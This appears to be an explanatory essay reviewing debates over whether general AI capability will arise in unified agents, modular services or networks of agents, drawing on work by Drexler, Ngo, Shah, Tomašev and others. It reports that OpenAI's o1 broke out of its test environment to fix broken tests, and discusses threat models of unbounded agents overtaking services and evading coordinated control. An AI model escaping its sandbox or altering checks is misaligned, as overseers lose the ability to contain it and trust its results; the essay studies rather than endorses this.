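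AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program, improved in a similar way. It first learned to predict human moves, which took it to professional level, and then became superhuman by playing against itself. Self-play let it try positions that did not appear in the human games it had trained on.

Branwen makes a strong case against systems that learn only from a fixed collection of data. His case for a unified agent is much weaker, because none of these choices requires a long-term goal or competence in more than one domain. AlphaGo, for example, only played Go. Branwen and Drexler even cite some of the same evidence, including a 2016 study in which Zoph and Le used reinforcement learning to design neural networks. Branwen reasonably takes the study as evidence that giving AI systems choices makes them better, and Drexler reasonably takes it as an example of a bounded service automating one part of AI research.

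A more recent version of the argument is about general models. *Aren't AIs just tools?*, part of the online companion to the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, claims that training AI to be more effective also tends to make it more driven. It points to an episode in which OpenAI's o1 model broke out of its test environment to fix broken tests. A single episode can't establish a trend, and o1 was still working on its assigned problem, but the episode suggests that giving a general model a bounded task may not limit the methods it uses. The same page observes that AI companies are trying to build agents because their customers want them. If those agents have broad and lasting assignments, this demand counts against Drexler's claim that agents offer no compelling value.

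### Looking inside the box

Most of these arguments rest on the intuition that a unified agent would naturally be more integrated, flexible or efficient than comparable services. Drexler, in emails that Shah published with his permission, argued that this is an illusion of simplicity, in which the agent looks fluent because nobody has said how it works. Some mechanism must let its abilities work together, and engineers could presumably use the same mechanism to connect services.

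He suggested that services could communicate through vectors that no person can read, and that developers could fine-tune services together if they often worked on the same tasks. This is a good reply to the claim that services must use clumsy interfaces that people designed, because the parts of Ngo's essay-writing system can learn a richer way to communicate if they need one.

Shah answered that as services become more integrated, they also become more opaque. This weakens two of the main safety advantages of separate services, because it becomes harder to know what information a particular service lacks and to notice when something malicious is going on. Ngo's dilemma therefore remains, since integrating the services can make Drexler's system competitive, but the more integrated they are, the more it resembles the system he wanted to avoid.

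Drexler's argument is stronger on shared faculties, because a common ability can itself be a component that many services use, as his playground example suggests. Shah suspected that subjects look as separate as Drexler claims only because human minds are limited, but said he didn't know how to argue the point further. One participant in the online discussion proposed training two networks on unrelated tasks, connecting their internal layers, and measuring how much each used the other. If a game-playing network helped with translating Greek, that would be evidence against Drexler's view.

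His reply is less effective against the argument from fast learning. Looking inside the agent would reveal some mechanism that lets it handle an unfamiliar job within hours, but that mechanism might not divide into bounded tasks that separate services could do equally fast. Shah thought that people could quickly do well in a new domain because they had a kind of optimisation that current machine learning lacked. He admitted that he did not understand it well, and neither side could say much about how a machine would do the same.

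End-to-end training poses the most serious difficulty for Drexler's argument. He is right that hiding complexity doesn't remove it, but if training finds the mechanism, no engineer has to design or even understand it, so the complexity may add little work for developers. A system can be very complicated inside and still be the easiest one to make. Language models are a clear example, as Drexler partly conceded in 2023.

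### Overtaking

Ngo expected that even if services reached superintelligence first, people would eventually have the technology to build unified agents with unbounded goals, and those agents would overtake the services. His reasons were that the agents would have a more efficient internal structure and would work harder at improving themselves.

The first reason is subject to the same uncertainties as the claims about integration. A collection of narrow, tightly constrained modules might improve quickly at the start, but Ngo thought it unlikely to be anywhere near the best design for continuing to improve. Shah thought it plausible that such a design was near the best, and saw no strong argument either way.

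The second reason is that an agent with a long-term goal has a motive to become more capable, since greater capability helps with almost any goal. Services improve only when people tell them to, and Ngo added in discussion with Shah that people are cautious and slow. Shah accepted that this made faster self-improvement by agents somewhat more likely, but he doubted the effect was large, because developers are not especially cautious about technology they believe is safe and might see the basic research behind a world of services the same way. Commercial competition could also give them reason to hurry.

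Part of Drexler's answer is that people can use superintelligent services to build defences if those services exist before dangerous agents do. Ngo objected that the world should not rely on global coordination to stop everyone from building an unbounded agent, because humans are generally bad at coordinating. Shah thought services might support a system of control over later agents, much as governments control most people now. He put the chance of this at maybe 5 per cent, and called the number completely made up.

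### Where the predictions differ

Despite his criticisms, Ngo was broadly sympathetic to Drexler's forecast that services would replace humans in most cognitively difficult jobs well before anyone built a single superhuman system. This might happen if deep learning keeps succeeding wherever there is plenty of data but never produces general reasoning. For example, a system could learn from court documents to imitate lawyers, and replace them in most cases, without understanding the law as they do. Ngo thought the services model might describe the early steps towards AGI well, but be less accurate about the later period that worried him most.

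So we could not tell which side was right even from very widespread automation by AI services. An impressive unified system would not be enough on its own either, since Drexler expects people to build one eventually.

Tracking what happens to a task after AI first masters it would be more informative. If Shah is right, structured systems should lead at first and then lose to integrated ones as computing power and data grow, whereas if Drexler is right, well-made structured systems should keep their lead, especially where conditions vary. One reviewer of Drexler's report proposed self-driving cars as a test. More than ten independently trained modules in the driving software would suggest that Drexler was right about modularity, and fewer than ten would suggest that he was wrong. The exact number is arbitrary, but the test is feasible.

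The two sides also disagree about how much a system gains from breadth. On Drexler's view, training one system on many unrelated subjects should bring diminishing returns, and new kinds of work should mostly lead to new or adapted services. Ngo's arguments imply that broad systems will keep benefiting from the abilities their tasks share, and will increasingly do unfamiliar jobs without retraining. If Ngo is right, customers should gradually stop choosing a service for each task and hand whole areas of responsibility to a broad system. Drexler would expect customers to keep buying specific results, even if they order them all through one assistant.

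The last disagreement is about how long superintelligent services would exist before a dangerous unified agent appeared. Drexler's argument depends on this interval being long enough for people to prepare. Ngo doubted that people would coordinate well enough to use the time. The computer scientist Wei Dai doubted that there would be much time, because somebody might assemble an agent from the services as soon as they became available.

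## The case that general capability could form in a network nobody designed

Drexler and his critics disagree about what people will choose to build. In a December 2025 paper, since revised, Tomašev and colleagues worry that general capability could arise without anyone planning it. They call this the patchwork AGI hypothesis.

The hypothesis starts from the uneven abilities of current AI models. General intelligence takes perception, memory, reasoning, creativity and a sense of what other people are thinking, among other abilities, and no single model convincingly has them all. A model may answer a doctoral-level science question and then make an embarrassing mistake on an easy one. But agents have different weaknesses because their developers gave them different training, tools and instructions, so one agent may be able to do what another can't.

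A toy calculation shows how much combining agents' skills could matter. Suppose a job needs ten skills, and each agent has any given skill with a probability of 0.6, independently of the other skills and the other agents. The chance that one agent has all ten is 0.6¹⁰, or about 0.6 per cent. Among five agents, the chance that a particular skill is missing from all of them is 0.4⁵, or about 1 per cent, so the group covers all ten skills about 90 per cent of the time. This advantage depends almost entirely on the agents' gaps being independent. If all five run on the same model and have the same gaps, the group is no more likely to cover all ten skills than one agent is.

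In practice, the gaps are probably far from independent. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), another Google DeepMind paper, describes specialisation in today's AI collectives as often superficial, because it comes from giving one general model different prompts. Such agents differ mainly in the tools and information they can use.

### Finding and joining the pieces

A network that contains the right skills still has to match them to the work. In the financial report that Tomašev and colleagues use as an example, Agent A does this by delegating the search to Agent B, the extraction of figures to Agent C and the analysis to Agent D. If no agent were good enough at some part of the job, A could divide that part further, describe it differently, or have several agents work on it together.

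When one company builds all four agents, its engineers can connect them however they like. In a network without a designer, A must find and use agents that strangers built. This is the purpose of agent protocols, which are shared rules for exchanging requests and results.

The Model Context Protocol (MCP), which Anthropic released in November 2024, connects AI systems to tools and data. For example, the owner of a database of company filings can set up a server that describes, in a standard form, which requests the database accepts. Any agent that supports the protocol can read the description and make a request. The Agent2Agent protocol (A2A), which Google introduced in 2025, connects agents to each other. An agent's owner publishes a "card" that lists its skills and how to reach it. Another agent can read the card, send the first agent a task, answer questions while it works, and collect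 the result without knowing which model the first agent runs on.

Connecting 20 agents to 50 tools without a common protocol could take 1,000 separate connectors, one for each pair. With a common protocol, each agent and each tool has to support it only once, for a total of 70 implementations. Tomašev and colleagues think the spread of such protocols may contribute as much to general capability as improvements in the agents themselves.

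They expect the timing to depend on the cost of putting agents to work. When firms adopted electricity and computers, they first spent heavily on reorganising, and measured productivity dipped before it rose. If agents remain expensive to connect, the network will stay sparse. If the cost falls to almost nothing, the network could grow faster than anyone can build safeguards. They also expect the network to stay varied, because a client with a routine job can use a cheap specialist that is good enough.

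Even with protocols, A still has to judge whether C's figures are right, because the abilities listed on an agent's card are its owner's claims. A can check revenue and net income against the filing. But if C had given an opinion on an unfamiliar point of tax law, A might need to know nearly as much tax law as C to judge it. An open network therefore needs either tasks that are easier to check than to do or some other reason to trust an unfamiliar agent's work.

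### Gradual and sudden arrival

Tomašev and colleagues describe two ways a network could become a patchwork AGI. It could happen gradually, as new agents and tools fill one gap after another, and there may never be a particular day on which the network becomes general. It could also happen suddenly, if the network already has the necessary skills but uses them badly until it gets a better orchestrator, introduced by people or by an automated process.

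A network's abilities could jump suddenly if its orchestrator got better at assigning work. Suppose a job takes twenty assignments and a single bad one ruins it. An orchestrator that gets each assignment right 90 per cent of the time will complete the job about 12 per cent of the time. One that gets each assignment right 99 per cent of the time will complete it about 82 per cent of the time. From outside, the network would seem to have acquired a new ability, although none of the agents doing the work had changed.

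But this version is less like an undesigned network, because somebody probably designed the orchestrator, and the developers could test it before release. General capability would be harder to foresee in a market or an open network, which has no central orchestrator.

In the weaker version of the hypothesis, the AI systems stay in charge but hire people for narrow jobs. This version could come true sooner. For example, a network reviewing a drug's safety might pay a toxicologist to interpret one tissue sample. We would learn from this who was running the review, but much less about what AI can do.

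### Could anyone tell that it had arrived?

A company can test a single AGI before releasing it, but a network that forms on its own has no release date, so Tomašev and colleagues suggest signs to watch for. The main one is routine success, across many domains, at tasks that no single member could do alone. Observers could also track the hardest tasks that any group completes, how often new collaborations produce new kinds of ability, and whether agents form stable clusters that exchange a lot of information, which the researchers call "intelligence cores". A sudden jump in problem-solving would be especially suspicious if the same agents were also accumulating resources and coordinating more closely.

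Researchers have already tried to measure the main sign. Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Superminds Test*, studied Moltbook, a social network for AI agents that opened in January 2026 and soon had more than two million of them. The agents run on general language models, so the study concerns many general systems in a loose network. Its criterion for collective intelligence is

g(f₁, …, fₙ, I) > max fᵢ(x)

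where fᵢ(x) is what agent i produces alone on task x, and g is what the group produces when it interacts in the way I. In words, the group has to beat its best member.

Li and colleagues planted agents that looked like ordinary users and posted three kinds of tasks. The hardest were difficult reasoning problems, including questions from the benchmark Humanity's Last Exam. Others required agents to combine information from several contributors, and the easiest required only taking turns in an activity such as counting. The network answered far fewer of the hard questions correctly than leading models did alone. Most posts of the other two kinds received no replies. When agents responded to a problem with scattered information, they often combined it correctly, so the researchers blame a lack of participation more than a lack of ability.

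This is evidence against the idea that a large enough population of capable agents will become collectively intelligent without further help. It is weaker evidence about a market in which agents are paid for useful answers, because agents on Moltbook had little reason to reply. A purpose-built network might also do better. *Holos* (2026) describes a system for connecting language-model agents across the web and claims to have demonstrated collective intelligence in it. But the claim is about a designed environment, so it concerns deliberate composition more than spontaneous emergence.

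The criterion would be harder to apply to the network Tomašev and colleagues have in mind, because someone would have to know what every member could do alone, including private agents that their owners keep changing. Counting new kinds of ability is harder still. If a network that analyses banks begins to analyse insurers, it isn't obvious whether it has gained an ability or reused an old one.

Clusters are easier to measure, at least on a public platform. *Topological collapse of higher-order interactions bottlenecks collective intelligence in AI agent societies* (Lu, Meng and colleagues, 2026) analysed 2.36 million Moltbook posts and 3.16 million comments, and found that 93.5 per cent of posts received no reply. Participation was also more unequal than in one of the comparison networks, which was formed from the face-to-face contacts of 403 people. The Gini coefficient, which is 0 when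 everyone participates equally and approaches 1 when a few members account for nearly all activity, was 0.86 on Moltbook and 0.37 in that network. Many Moltbook threads looked like group discussions but consisted of a popular agent and a crowd of commenters who ignored each other.

So a dense centre in a network may be many agents responding to a few popular ones rather than an intelligence core. It is also hard to know what each point in the network represents. Lu and colleagues found that 66 per cent of the agents showed at least one sign of being coordinated puppet accounts, and Tomašev and colleagues themselves note that agents can be deleted, restarted or copied, and can create other agents.

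Even a perfect map of a network's connections would not show what the network can do. When Lu and colleagues placed 22 language models in identical patterns of interaction, a new norm spread to almost every agent with some models and to almost none with others. They conclude that the pattern of connections limits which kinds of collective behaviour are possible but does not determine which one occurs. Spreading a norm also falls far short of solving a difficult problem. An observer can use clusters to decide where to look, but must give a cluster tasks to find out what it can do.

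### Intelligence explosions as social events

Under the patchwork hypothesis, a network is one way AGI might arrive. *Agentic AI and the next intelligence explosion*, a March 2026 essay by Evans, Bratton and Agüera y Arcas, makes the bolder claim that intelligence has always grown through networks. It argues that each earlier leap came from a new social unit and not from better individual brains, and it calls the picture of one enormous self-improving mind "almost certainly wrong".

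The essay begins its history with primates, whose intelligence grew with the size of their groups. Language then let people build on what earlier generations knew. Writing, law and bureaucracy stored knowledge in institutions that outlasted their members. A Sumerian scribe who kept grain accounts did not understand their role in the economy, so the essay regards the accounting system as functionally more intelligent than he was. Language models continue the series because they learn from the written record of this social activity.

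The next step, on this account, is a mixed society of people and AI agents. An agent facing a hard problem could copy itself, give each copy a different part, and merge their results. A copy that got stuck could do the same. Evans and colleagues compare the result to a growing city. They name Moltbook as an early glimpse of it, though agents there have so far mostly failed to engage with what the others say.

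The history is suggestive, but it supports less than the essay claims. In the usual social explanation of primate intelligence, group life favoured animals with more capable brains, so the first leap involved better individuals. The later leaps joined people who were already generally intelligent. The scribe may not have understood the economy, but he could raise children, settle a quarrel and learn another trade. His example helps us imagine how general systems could become more capable together, but it gives little reason to think that narrow ones would become general.

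### A society of thought

The essay's evidence about AI comes from a study that two of the essay's authors co-wrote. *Reasoning Models Generate Societies of Thought* (Kim, Lai and colleagues, 2026) examines reasoning models, which are language models trained to work through a problem at length before answering. It proposes that these models reason better partly because they simulate a conversation between different points of view.

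The researchers gave 8,262 problems in mathematics, science, logic and other subjects to two reasoning models, DeepSeek-R1 and QwQ-32B, and to four ordinary language models. They then used another AI model to check the written reasoning for questions followed by answers, shifts of perspective, conflicts between perspectives, and attempts to reconcile them. DeepSeek-R1's reasoning was about 35 percentage points more likely to contain questions followed by answers than that of DeepSeek-V3, an ordinary model built on the same base, and about 21 points more likely to contain shifts of perspective. These comparisons used the same problems and adjusted for the greater length of R1's reasoning.

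In one chemistry problem, the judging model identified five perspectives in R1's reasoning, including a sceptical one that rechecked assumptions and another that recalled similar reactions. To test the judge, Kim and colleagues gave it transcripts of human debates without the speakers' names, and its estimates of the number of speakers correlated strongly with the actual number (0.86). The judge can evidently count real speakers, but that doesn't establish that a text by a single model contains separate speakers.

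A second experiment tested whether the conversation helps. It used a smaller model with 8 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network) that had been trained to imitate R1. The researchers found a pattern of internal activity that tends to accompany expressions of surprise such as "Oh!" in conversation, and they strengthened or weakened it while the model worked on 1,024 arithmetic puzzles. In one puzzle, the goal is to make 32 from the numbers 25, 30, 3 and 4, and a solution is (30 − 25 + 3) × 4. Strengthening the pattern raised accuracy from 27.1 to 54.8 per cent, and weakening it lowered accuracy to 23.8 per cent.

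Finally, the researchers trained the 3-billion-parameter model Qwen-2.5-3B on the same kind of puzzle, rewarding correct answers and, to a small extent, the right format. Over 250 training steps, its accuracy rose from almost zero to about 58 per cent, and self-questioning and self-contradiction became more common in its output, although the researchers had not rewarded either. In another version, they first trained models on worked solutions written as either dialogues or monologues. After 40 steps of training by reward, the Qwen model reached 38 per cent accuracy if it had been trained on dialogues and 28 per cent if on monologues. With Llama-3.2-3B, the figures after 150 steps were 40 and 18 per cent.

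The comparison of dialogue with monologue is especially strong evidence, since both groups saw the same problems with correct answers. But the essay's claim that conversation "causally accounts" for the advantage of leading reasoning models goes beyond the evidence. The direct interventions used small models and mostly one arithmetic game, and the evidence for DeepSeek-R1 itself is a statistical association. Strengthening the pattern also made the small model check its answers much more often, so some of the gain may come from self-checking rather than from conversation itself.

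This evidence probably doesn't support a claim about many separate systems. The voices in a reasoning model use the same network and all have access to everything written so far. They don't have to find each other, agree on a format or decide which of the others to trust, and they have no competing owners. Training also improves the whole conversation at once by rewarding its final answer. This is close to the end-to-end training that Shah thought would favour integrated systems.

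If anything, the study weakens the case that a network is necessary. Variety of approach was one of the best reasons to expect a group to outperform a fast individual, and here a single model seems to produce some of that variety by itself. Kim and colleagues do not take sides on whether the reasoning is a discussion within a simulated group or one mind imagining such a discussion. Either way, it happens inside one general model, which matters more for the question of where general capability will appear first.

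### Do many experts make one intelligence?

Some researchers would deny that a network was intelligent if it covered every task people do only by containing a separate specialist for each. *Large Language Models and Emergence* (2025), by David Krakauer, John Krakauer and Melanie Mitchell, distinguishes emergent capabilities from emergent intelligence. A language model gains a capability when, for example, its accuracy at adding three-digit numbers rises from 1 to 80 per cent as the model gets larger. Intelligence, in their view, means doing "more with less" by applying a few compact ideas to many problems. Their example is the inverse square law, which describes gravity, electric force and the fading of sound. By this definition, "vast assemblages of diverse calculators" would not count as intelligent.

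In *Emergence is Overrated*, the philosopher Daniel Kilov (2026) replies that this standard would exclude most human thinking. In a well-known experiment, participants had to work out how to destroy a tumour with radiation without harming the tissue around it. The answer is to aim several weak rays at the tumour from different directions. Some participants had earlier read about a general who captured a fortress by sending small groups of soldiers along different roads. In one version of the experiment, only 3 of 15 found the solution when nobody told them that the story was relevant. In another version, every participant who was told to use the story found it.

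Human experts are often inflexible. Neurologists do poorly at diagnosing heart disease, and radiologists are no better than anyone else at finding Waldo in a crowded picture. Expert bridge players adapt less easily than weaker players to arbitrary changes in the rules. Kilov concludes that expertise consists mainly of a vast store of patterns, each useful in a small area. He argues that if this counts as intelligence in people, it should also count as intelligence in an "archipelago" of millions of specialised AI modules with few connections between them.

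Kilov is persuasive about how narrow expertise can be. But a neurologist who misreads a heart scan could retrain as a cardiologist, and she can already follow an argument, plan a holiday and see that a patient is frightened. The experiments test skills people already have, and are much weaker evidence about the ability to acquire new ones. An archipelago of narrow skills would need something like Drexler's development services to add a skill whenever a new kind of problem appeared. Kilov also accepts that people sometimes carry a deep principle from one field to another, so the comparison shows that human intelligence includes many narrow skills, but leaves open whether it includes anything more.

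Part of the dispute is about the word "intelligence", and a client who only wants a correct diagnosis can ignore it. The rest is about whether a network could solve problems that no specialist has met before. The tumour experiment gives some reason to think it might, because people could use the analogy once somebody pointed it out, and one agent might point out an analogy to another. But in the experiment, the hint came from researchers who already knew the answer. A network would need a member that could see how the tumour problem resembles the fortress problem, and Krakauer, Krakauer and Mitchell say a collection of calculators would lack that ability.

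### If single models stop being patchy

The patchwork hypothesis is partly a forecast that general capability may appear in a network before it appears in any one system. For that to happen, even the best individual models must remain incomplete until the network has it. As evidence that they are incomplete, Tomašev and colleagues write that most models have a time horizon below three hours on software tasks. This measure comes from METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems. A model with a three-hour time horizon succeeds half the time on tasks that would take a skilled person three hours.

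That figure was soon out of date. In May 2026, METR's tracker, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, listed an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview with a time horizon of "at least 16 hours". METR gave no exact figure because it considers measurements above 16 hours unreliable with its current tasks. Most models may still be below three hours, but that doesn't help the hypothesis if the best one is nearly general. The new figure also makes it harder to tell whether general capability has emerged in a group, because evaluators who want to show that a group can handle longer tasks than its best member first need tasks long enough to find that member's limit.

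A model with a long time horizon can still have uneven skills. The horizon is the length of task a model completes half the time in one kind of work, and a model that completes two days of programming might still fail at something a child finds easy. Genewein and colleagues list several abilities that current models still lack, including continuing to learn after release and making reliable decisions in changing environments.

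Nearly all current models have those gaps, which raises a different problem for the hypothesis. A network can work around some common limits, for instance by giving each agent a different part of a document that is too long for any of them to read at once, but agents can't get a skill from each other if none of them has it. The hypothesis is therefore most plausible if individual models remain uneven in their abilities but have different weaknesses. That is less likely than it seemed in 2025, because the best models are improving rapidly and many agents run on a small number of base models.

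Even if one model could do everything, there would still be reasons to use networks of agents. The model would need permission to read a hospital's records or spend a company's money, so agents acting for different owners would have to deal with each other. Specialized models might also remain cheaper. These are good reasons to expect a large economy of agents, but individual models would already have general capability before that economy connected them.

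The remaining claim would be about the next stage, from AGI to superintelligence. Genewein and colleagues treat groups of AGI agents as one of four possible routes to superintelligence, which they informally describe as AI that exceeds the abilities of large human organisations. These groups might run as automated companies or trade in markets. Collective intelligence in human organisations seems to come both from dividing the work and from people knowing different things. The gains in today's AI groups often come from parallel work alone, and Genewein and colleagues consider it an open question how far copies of one language model can go beyond that. This could still explain how superintelligence emerges from many systems, but those systems would be general from the start.

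## Do specialised systems beat general ones?

Drexler wrote in his 2019 report that broad capabilities are "best built by composing well-focused competencies", and he doubted that a single system could generalise across all human knowledge. That view was reasonable at the time, when researchers mostly produced new AI abilities by training new programs.

Language models have made very broad systems common. The remaining disagreement is about whether breadth raises costs or lowers quality enough that specialised systems would still win.

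### What foundation models changed

The AI researcher Matthew Barnett reconsidered Drexler's report more than four years after it came out, and thought Drexler had missed the importance of foundation models, which are general models that developers train once and then adapt to many uses. Barnett had read the report as describing a future in which developers train a new model from scratch for each task, using as little computing power as the task allows, and automation spreads gradually from the tasks that are cheapest to automate to the most expensive. He acknowledged that Drexler might not have meant this.

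Training a specialised model from scratch made sense when training took little compute, as it mostly did in 2018. It makes much less sense if the model needs around 10²⁵ arithmetic operations of training to do its job adequately. Adapting a foundation model to another task takes a small fraction of that compute, because the model already has most of the abilities the task requires.

Barnett concluded from this that few companies can afford to train a leading model, so most AI services will be built on a handful of base models. A flaw in one of those could then appear in thousands of seemingly unrelated products. On the other hand, he thought such a concentrated industry might be easier to control.

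Drexler's model is compatible with much of this criticism. He already mentions services "both narrow and broad" in his report's abstract, and a company that adapts one model to ten jobs has ten services. Barnett also expected specialised versions to remain common, because a general model costs more to run. A translation system could do without most of the breadth that a system managing a whole company might need.

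This reply keeps a world of AI services plausible, but it doesn't save the idea that general capability comes from combining narrow systems. Drexler's concessions in 2023 had already weakened that idea.

### Building once and using often

Suppose a company wants AI to do ten tasks. All ten need some shared abilities, such as following written instructions, which cost 8 units to develop. Each task also needs its own specific abilities, which cost 2 units. Building ten specialised systems separately costs 10 × (8 + 2) = 100 units. Building one general system costs 8 + 10 × 2 = 28 units, because the company develops the shared abilities only once.

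The general system is larger, however, and suppose it therefore costs 0.01 more each time somebody uses it. After 7,200 uses, the extra running costs come to 72 and have consumed the whole saving. With *n* tasks, a shared part costing *s* and an extra cost per use of *c*, this happens after

(n − 1)s / c

uses. Beyond that point, the separate systems are cheaper.

Whether 7,200 is a small number depends on the units. If the shared part costs $80 million, each specific part costs $20 million and the general system costs one extra cent per use, the general system saves $720 million, which its extra running costs cancel out after 72 billion uses. A service for patent lawyers might never be used that much, but a chatbot that answers a billion requests a day would reach that total in 72 days.

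The company could also build the general system and then compress it into a small model for each task. Suppose compression costs 1 per task, bringing the total to 38, and the small models are as cheap to run as models built from scratch. Building each model separately is then more expensive, however much the models are used. Compared with using the general system for everything, compression recovers its cost after 1,000 uses. Barnett expected roughly this combination of general development and specialised products, and it seems the most likely outcome if the tasks share as much as the example supposes.

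The tasks may have little in common. If the shared part costs 2 and the part specific to each task costs 8, separate systems for ten tasks still cost 100 to build, but a general system costs 82. The saving is only 18, and it is gone after 1,800 uses. Ngo argues that people use the same mental faculties for most kinds of work, which amounts to claiming that the shared part is large.

By contrast, *An Alternative Trajectory for Generative AI* (Belova, Kansal and colleagues, 2026) proposes "societies" of small language models, each with expert knowledge of one domain. The paper argues that most of the energy AI consumes now goes into using models rather than training them, especially since reasoning models began to work at length on each question. In the proposed system, a small general-purpose orchestrator would handle a question about a new drug by consulting a legal model and a biochemistry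 model and leaving the others idle. A hospital could replace its legal model without retraining the rest.

Belova and colleagues think small models could become experts by learning from carefully chosen material and from explicit abstractions, such as a map of medical facts or a formal language for proofs. Just training them on less material would not be enough. One of their examples is AlphaGeometry, a narrow system that solved problems at the level of the International Mathematical Olympiad by combining a learned model with a program that makes geometric deductions.

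Geometry is an unusually favourable case, though, because a program can check every step. Nobody has a comparable formal language for negotiating a treaty or running a school, and creating one would add to the work specific to each domain. The orchestrator also has to recognise that a question about a drug has a legal side, and then make sense of two conflicting expert answers. This is probably why Belova and colleagues give the job to a general-purpose model.

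### How much do tasks share?

In 1904 the psychologist Charles Spearman observed that people who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others, and he proposed that a general factor, which he called *g*, explained this. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (Krakauer, 2026) applies the same kind of analysis to AI models, with benchmarks in place of mental tests.

His method, principal component analysis, finds the weighted total of the test scores that captures the most variation between test-takers. For two tests with a correlation of *r*, that total captures (1 + r)/2 of the variation, which is 50 per cent if the tests are uncorrelated and 90 per cent if their correlation is 0.8. A high share means one number describes the test-takers well, because those who are better at one thing are usually better at the rest.

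Krakauer collected scores for 39 language models from 2019 to 2025 on 14 benchmarks, but could find scores for only 42 per cent of the model-benchmark pairs. Nineteen models had complete scores on five benchmarks covering general knowledge, school arithmetic, harder mathematics, programming and advanced science. A single factor accounted for 90 per cent of the variation in those scores, compared with the usual 40 to 60 per cent for human tests.

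He then took four of the benchmarks, leaving out advanced science, and analysed each period separately:

| Period | Models | Share captured by one factor |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 to February 2023 | 3 | 79% |
| March 2023 to March 2024 | 8 | 92% |
| April to September 2024 | 7 | 80% |
| From September 2024 | 4 | 64% |

The last period begins with the arrival of reasoning models. Krakauer suggests that a second factor was emerging, which separated models good at long chains of reasoning from models good at recalling many facts. If so, AI systems were beginning to specialise while all remaining general.

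The fall to 64 per cent is very weak evidence. Krakauer largely accepts this, calling the statistics provisional and saying that four models cannot confirm a second factor. Even if the four tests had nothing in common, one factor would on average account for between half and two-thirds of the variation between four models by chance. The tests had also become too easy. Once every leading model scores above 90 per cent on a benchmark, the remaining differences may be mostly noise, which doesn't correlate from one test to another.

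Larger samples still show a strong general factor. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) analysed 156 models on 10 benchmarks and found that one factor accounted for 75 per cent of the variation. *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models* (2023) found 65.6 per cent across 12 tests. The studies used different tests and statistical methods, so the difference between these figures is not a trend.

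These results don't compare general models with specialists, because every system tested was a language model. AlphaGeometry would fail nearly all of these tests despite being excellent at geometry. The correlations may also arise simply because, as Krakauer points out, early models are bad at everything and late ones good at everything, and most models learn from overlapping text. Even if so, when developers spent more on training, they usually got improvements in many subjects together, as one would expect if the shared part of each task is large.

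### A proof that specialists should win

Liao, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, argue mathematically that systems of specialised agents should increasingly outperform a single model as the range of tasks grows. They call the disadvantage of generality the "Average Trap".

A model with only one adjustable number shows how the trap works. Suppose the best setting is 0 for one task and 2 for another, and the error on each task is the square of the distance from its best setting. If both tasks matter equally, training will settle on 1, and the model will have an error of 1 on each. Two specialists would have no error at all. For many tasks, Liao and colleagues estimate the extra error of a single model as

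½ Σ αₖ ‖θ − θₖ‖²

Here θ is the model's actual setting, θₖ is the best setting for task *k*, and αₖ is that task's share of the work. The formula's measure of distance gives more weight to deviations that raise the task's error steeply.

The small model can't do both tasks perfectly because it has to use the same setting for each. If its setting were a + bt instead, where *t* is 0 for one task and 1 for the other, it could do both perfectly with a = 0 and b = 2. A language model has billions of adjustable numbers and can usually tell whether it has been asked for a poem or a proof. The derivation also assumes that each task's best setting has no equally good settings near it, but a very large network may have many settings that do a task equally well, including some that suit every task. Liao and colleagues reply that the penalty remains as long as training for one task interferes with training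 for another. This interference does occur, but the proof doesn't show that it is large.

Liao and colleagues' other argument is about data. If examples can vary in *D* independent ways, or dimensions, a learner needs about 2ᴰ times as much data to halve its error. They suppose that a single model faces all the dimensions of the world, while each specialist faces only the few that matter for its own task. If the world has 20 dimensions and each task has 5, the single model needs about a million times as much data to halve its error, and a specialist needs only 32 times as much.

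This enormous advantage comes mostly from the learning rate the paper assumes for the single model. That rate applies when inputs can fill the whole space, but in the paper's description of the world, the inputs for each task lie on a surface with few dimensions. A single model could use these surfaces too. Even a program that just looked up the most similar past example would benefit from them, because that example would usually lie on the same surface as the new input.

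A system of specialists also needs a way to send each task to the right one. Liao and colleagues show that this gets harder as the number of specialists grows, and that beyond an optimal number, routing mistakes outweigh the gains from adding more. They assume that different tasks depend on almost entirely separate features of the input, which they describe as a best case, and they accept that the advantage of specialists shrinks when tasks overlap. The argument therefore depends on how much tasks overlap, which they assume rather than measure.

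They also accept that mixture-of-experts models, such as the translation network Drexler cited, follow the same principle. They think separate agents can go further, because agents can use outside tools, work in several steps and form more complicated arrangements. That may be true, but it doesn't follow from the argument about routing.

### An auction among specialists

In *Economy of Minds*, Qi, Su and colleagues (2026) tested specialists directly against a generalist by making them compete in a small market. Each agent has a condition for when to act, instructions for what to do, and a fixed bid. At each step, the agents whose conditions apply enter an auction. The highest bidder acts and pays its bid to the agent that acted before it. Agents keep any reward their actions earn.

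Suppose a planner wins with a bid of 2, an executor then wins with 4, and a verifier finishes the job with a bid of 5 and earns a reward of 8. The planner pays 2 and receives 4 from the executor, for a profit of 2. The executor makes a profit of 1 and the verifier a profit of 3. If the planner left the work in a hopeless state, no agent would pay for the next step. Agents also pay rent, so idle ones eventually go bankrupt. The system replaces them and copies rich agents with small changes to their instructions.

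In each experiment, all the agents run on the same fixed language model and differ in their instructions, their tools or the length of their answers, so they are specialised roles for a general model rather than narrow systems.

In the financial experiment, agents answered questions about company filings, and each specialist could use only one of four tools. Qi and colleagues then added a generalist to the market and let it use all four. Its descendants multiplied briefly after about eleven tasks, but soon only one generalist was left. The number of specialists that searched official filings grew to between five and eight, as did the number that searched the web.

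Qi and colleagues attribute this to how the instructions evolved. The agent for filings learned to check the exact company, fiscal period and document type. The generalist accumulated advice about being careful with everything, which made it safer but gave it no advantage at any particular step. The explanation is plausible but comes from a single benchmark. The generalist also survived, and a count of agents doesn't measure how much useful work each kind did.

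After training, the market answered 60 per cent of the financial test questions correctly, compared with 45 per cent for one agent with all the tools. But the test had only 20 questions, so the difference is three answers. In a separate set of runs, the market averaged 52.5 per cent.

On the MATH benchmark of competition problems, a market of Llama-3.1-8B agents that could write only short answers improved from 15.9 per cent to an average of 43.9 per cent. The same model without the restrictions scored 51.9 per cent, a figure Qi and colleagues took from its official results. The market's best run beat that score, with 57.0 per cent, but a typical run did worse.

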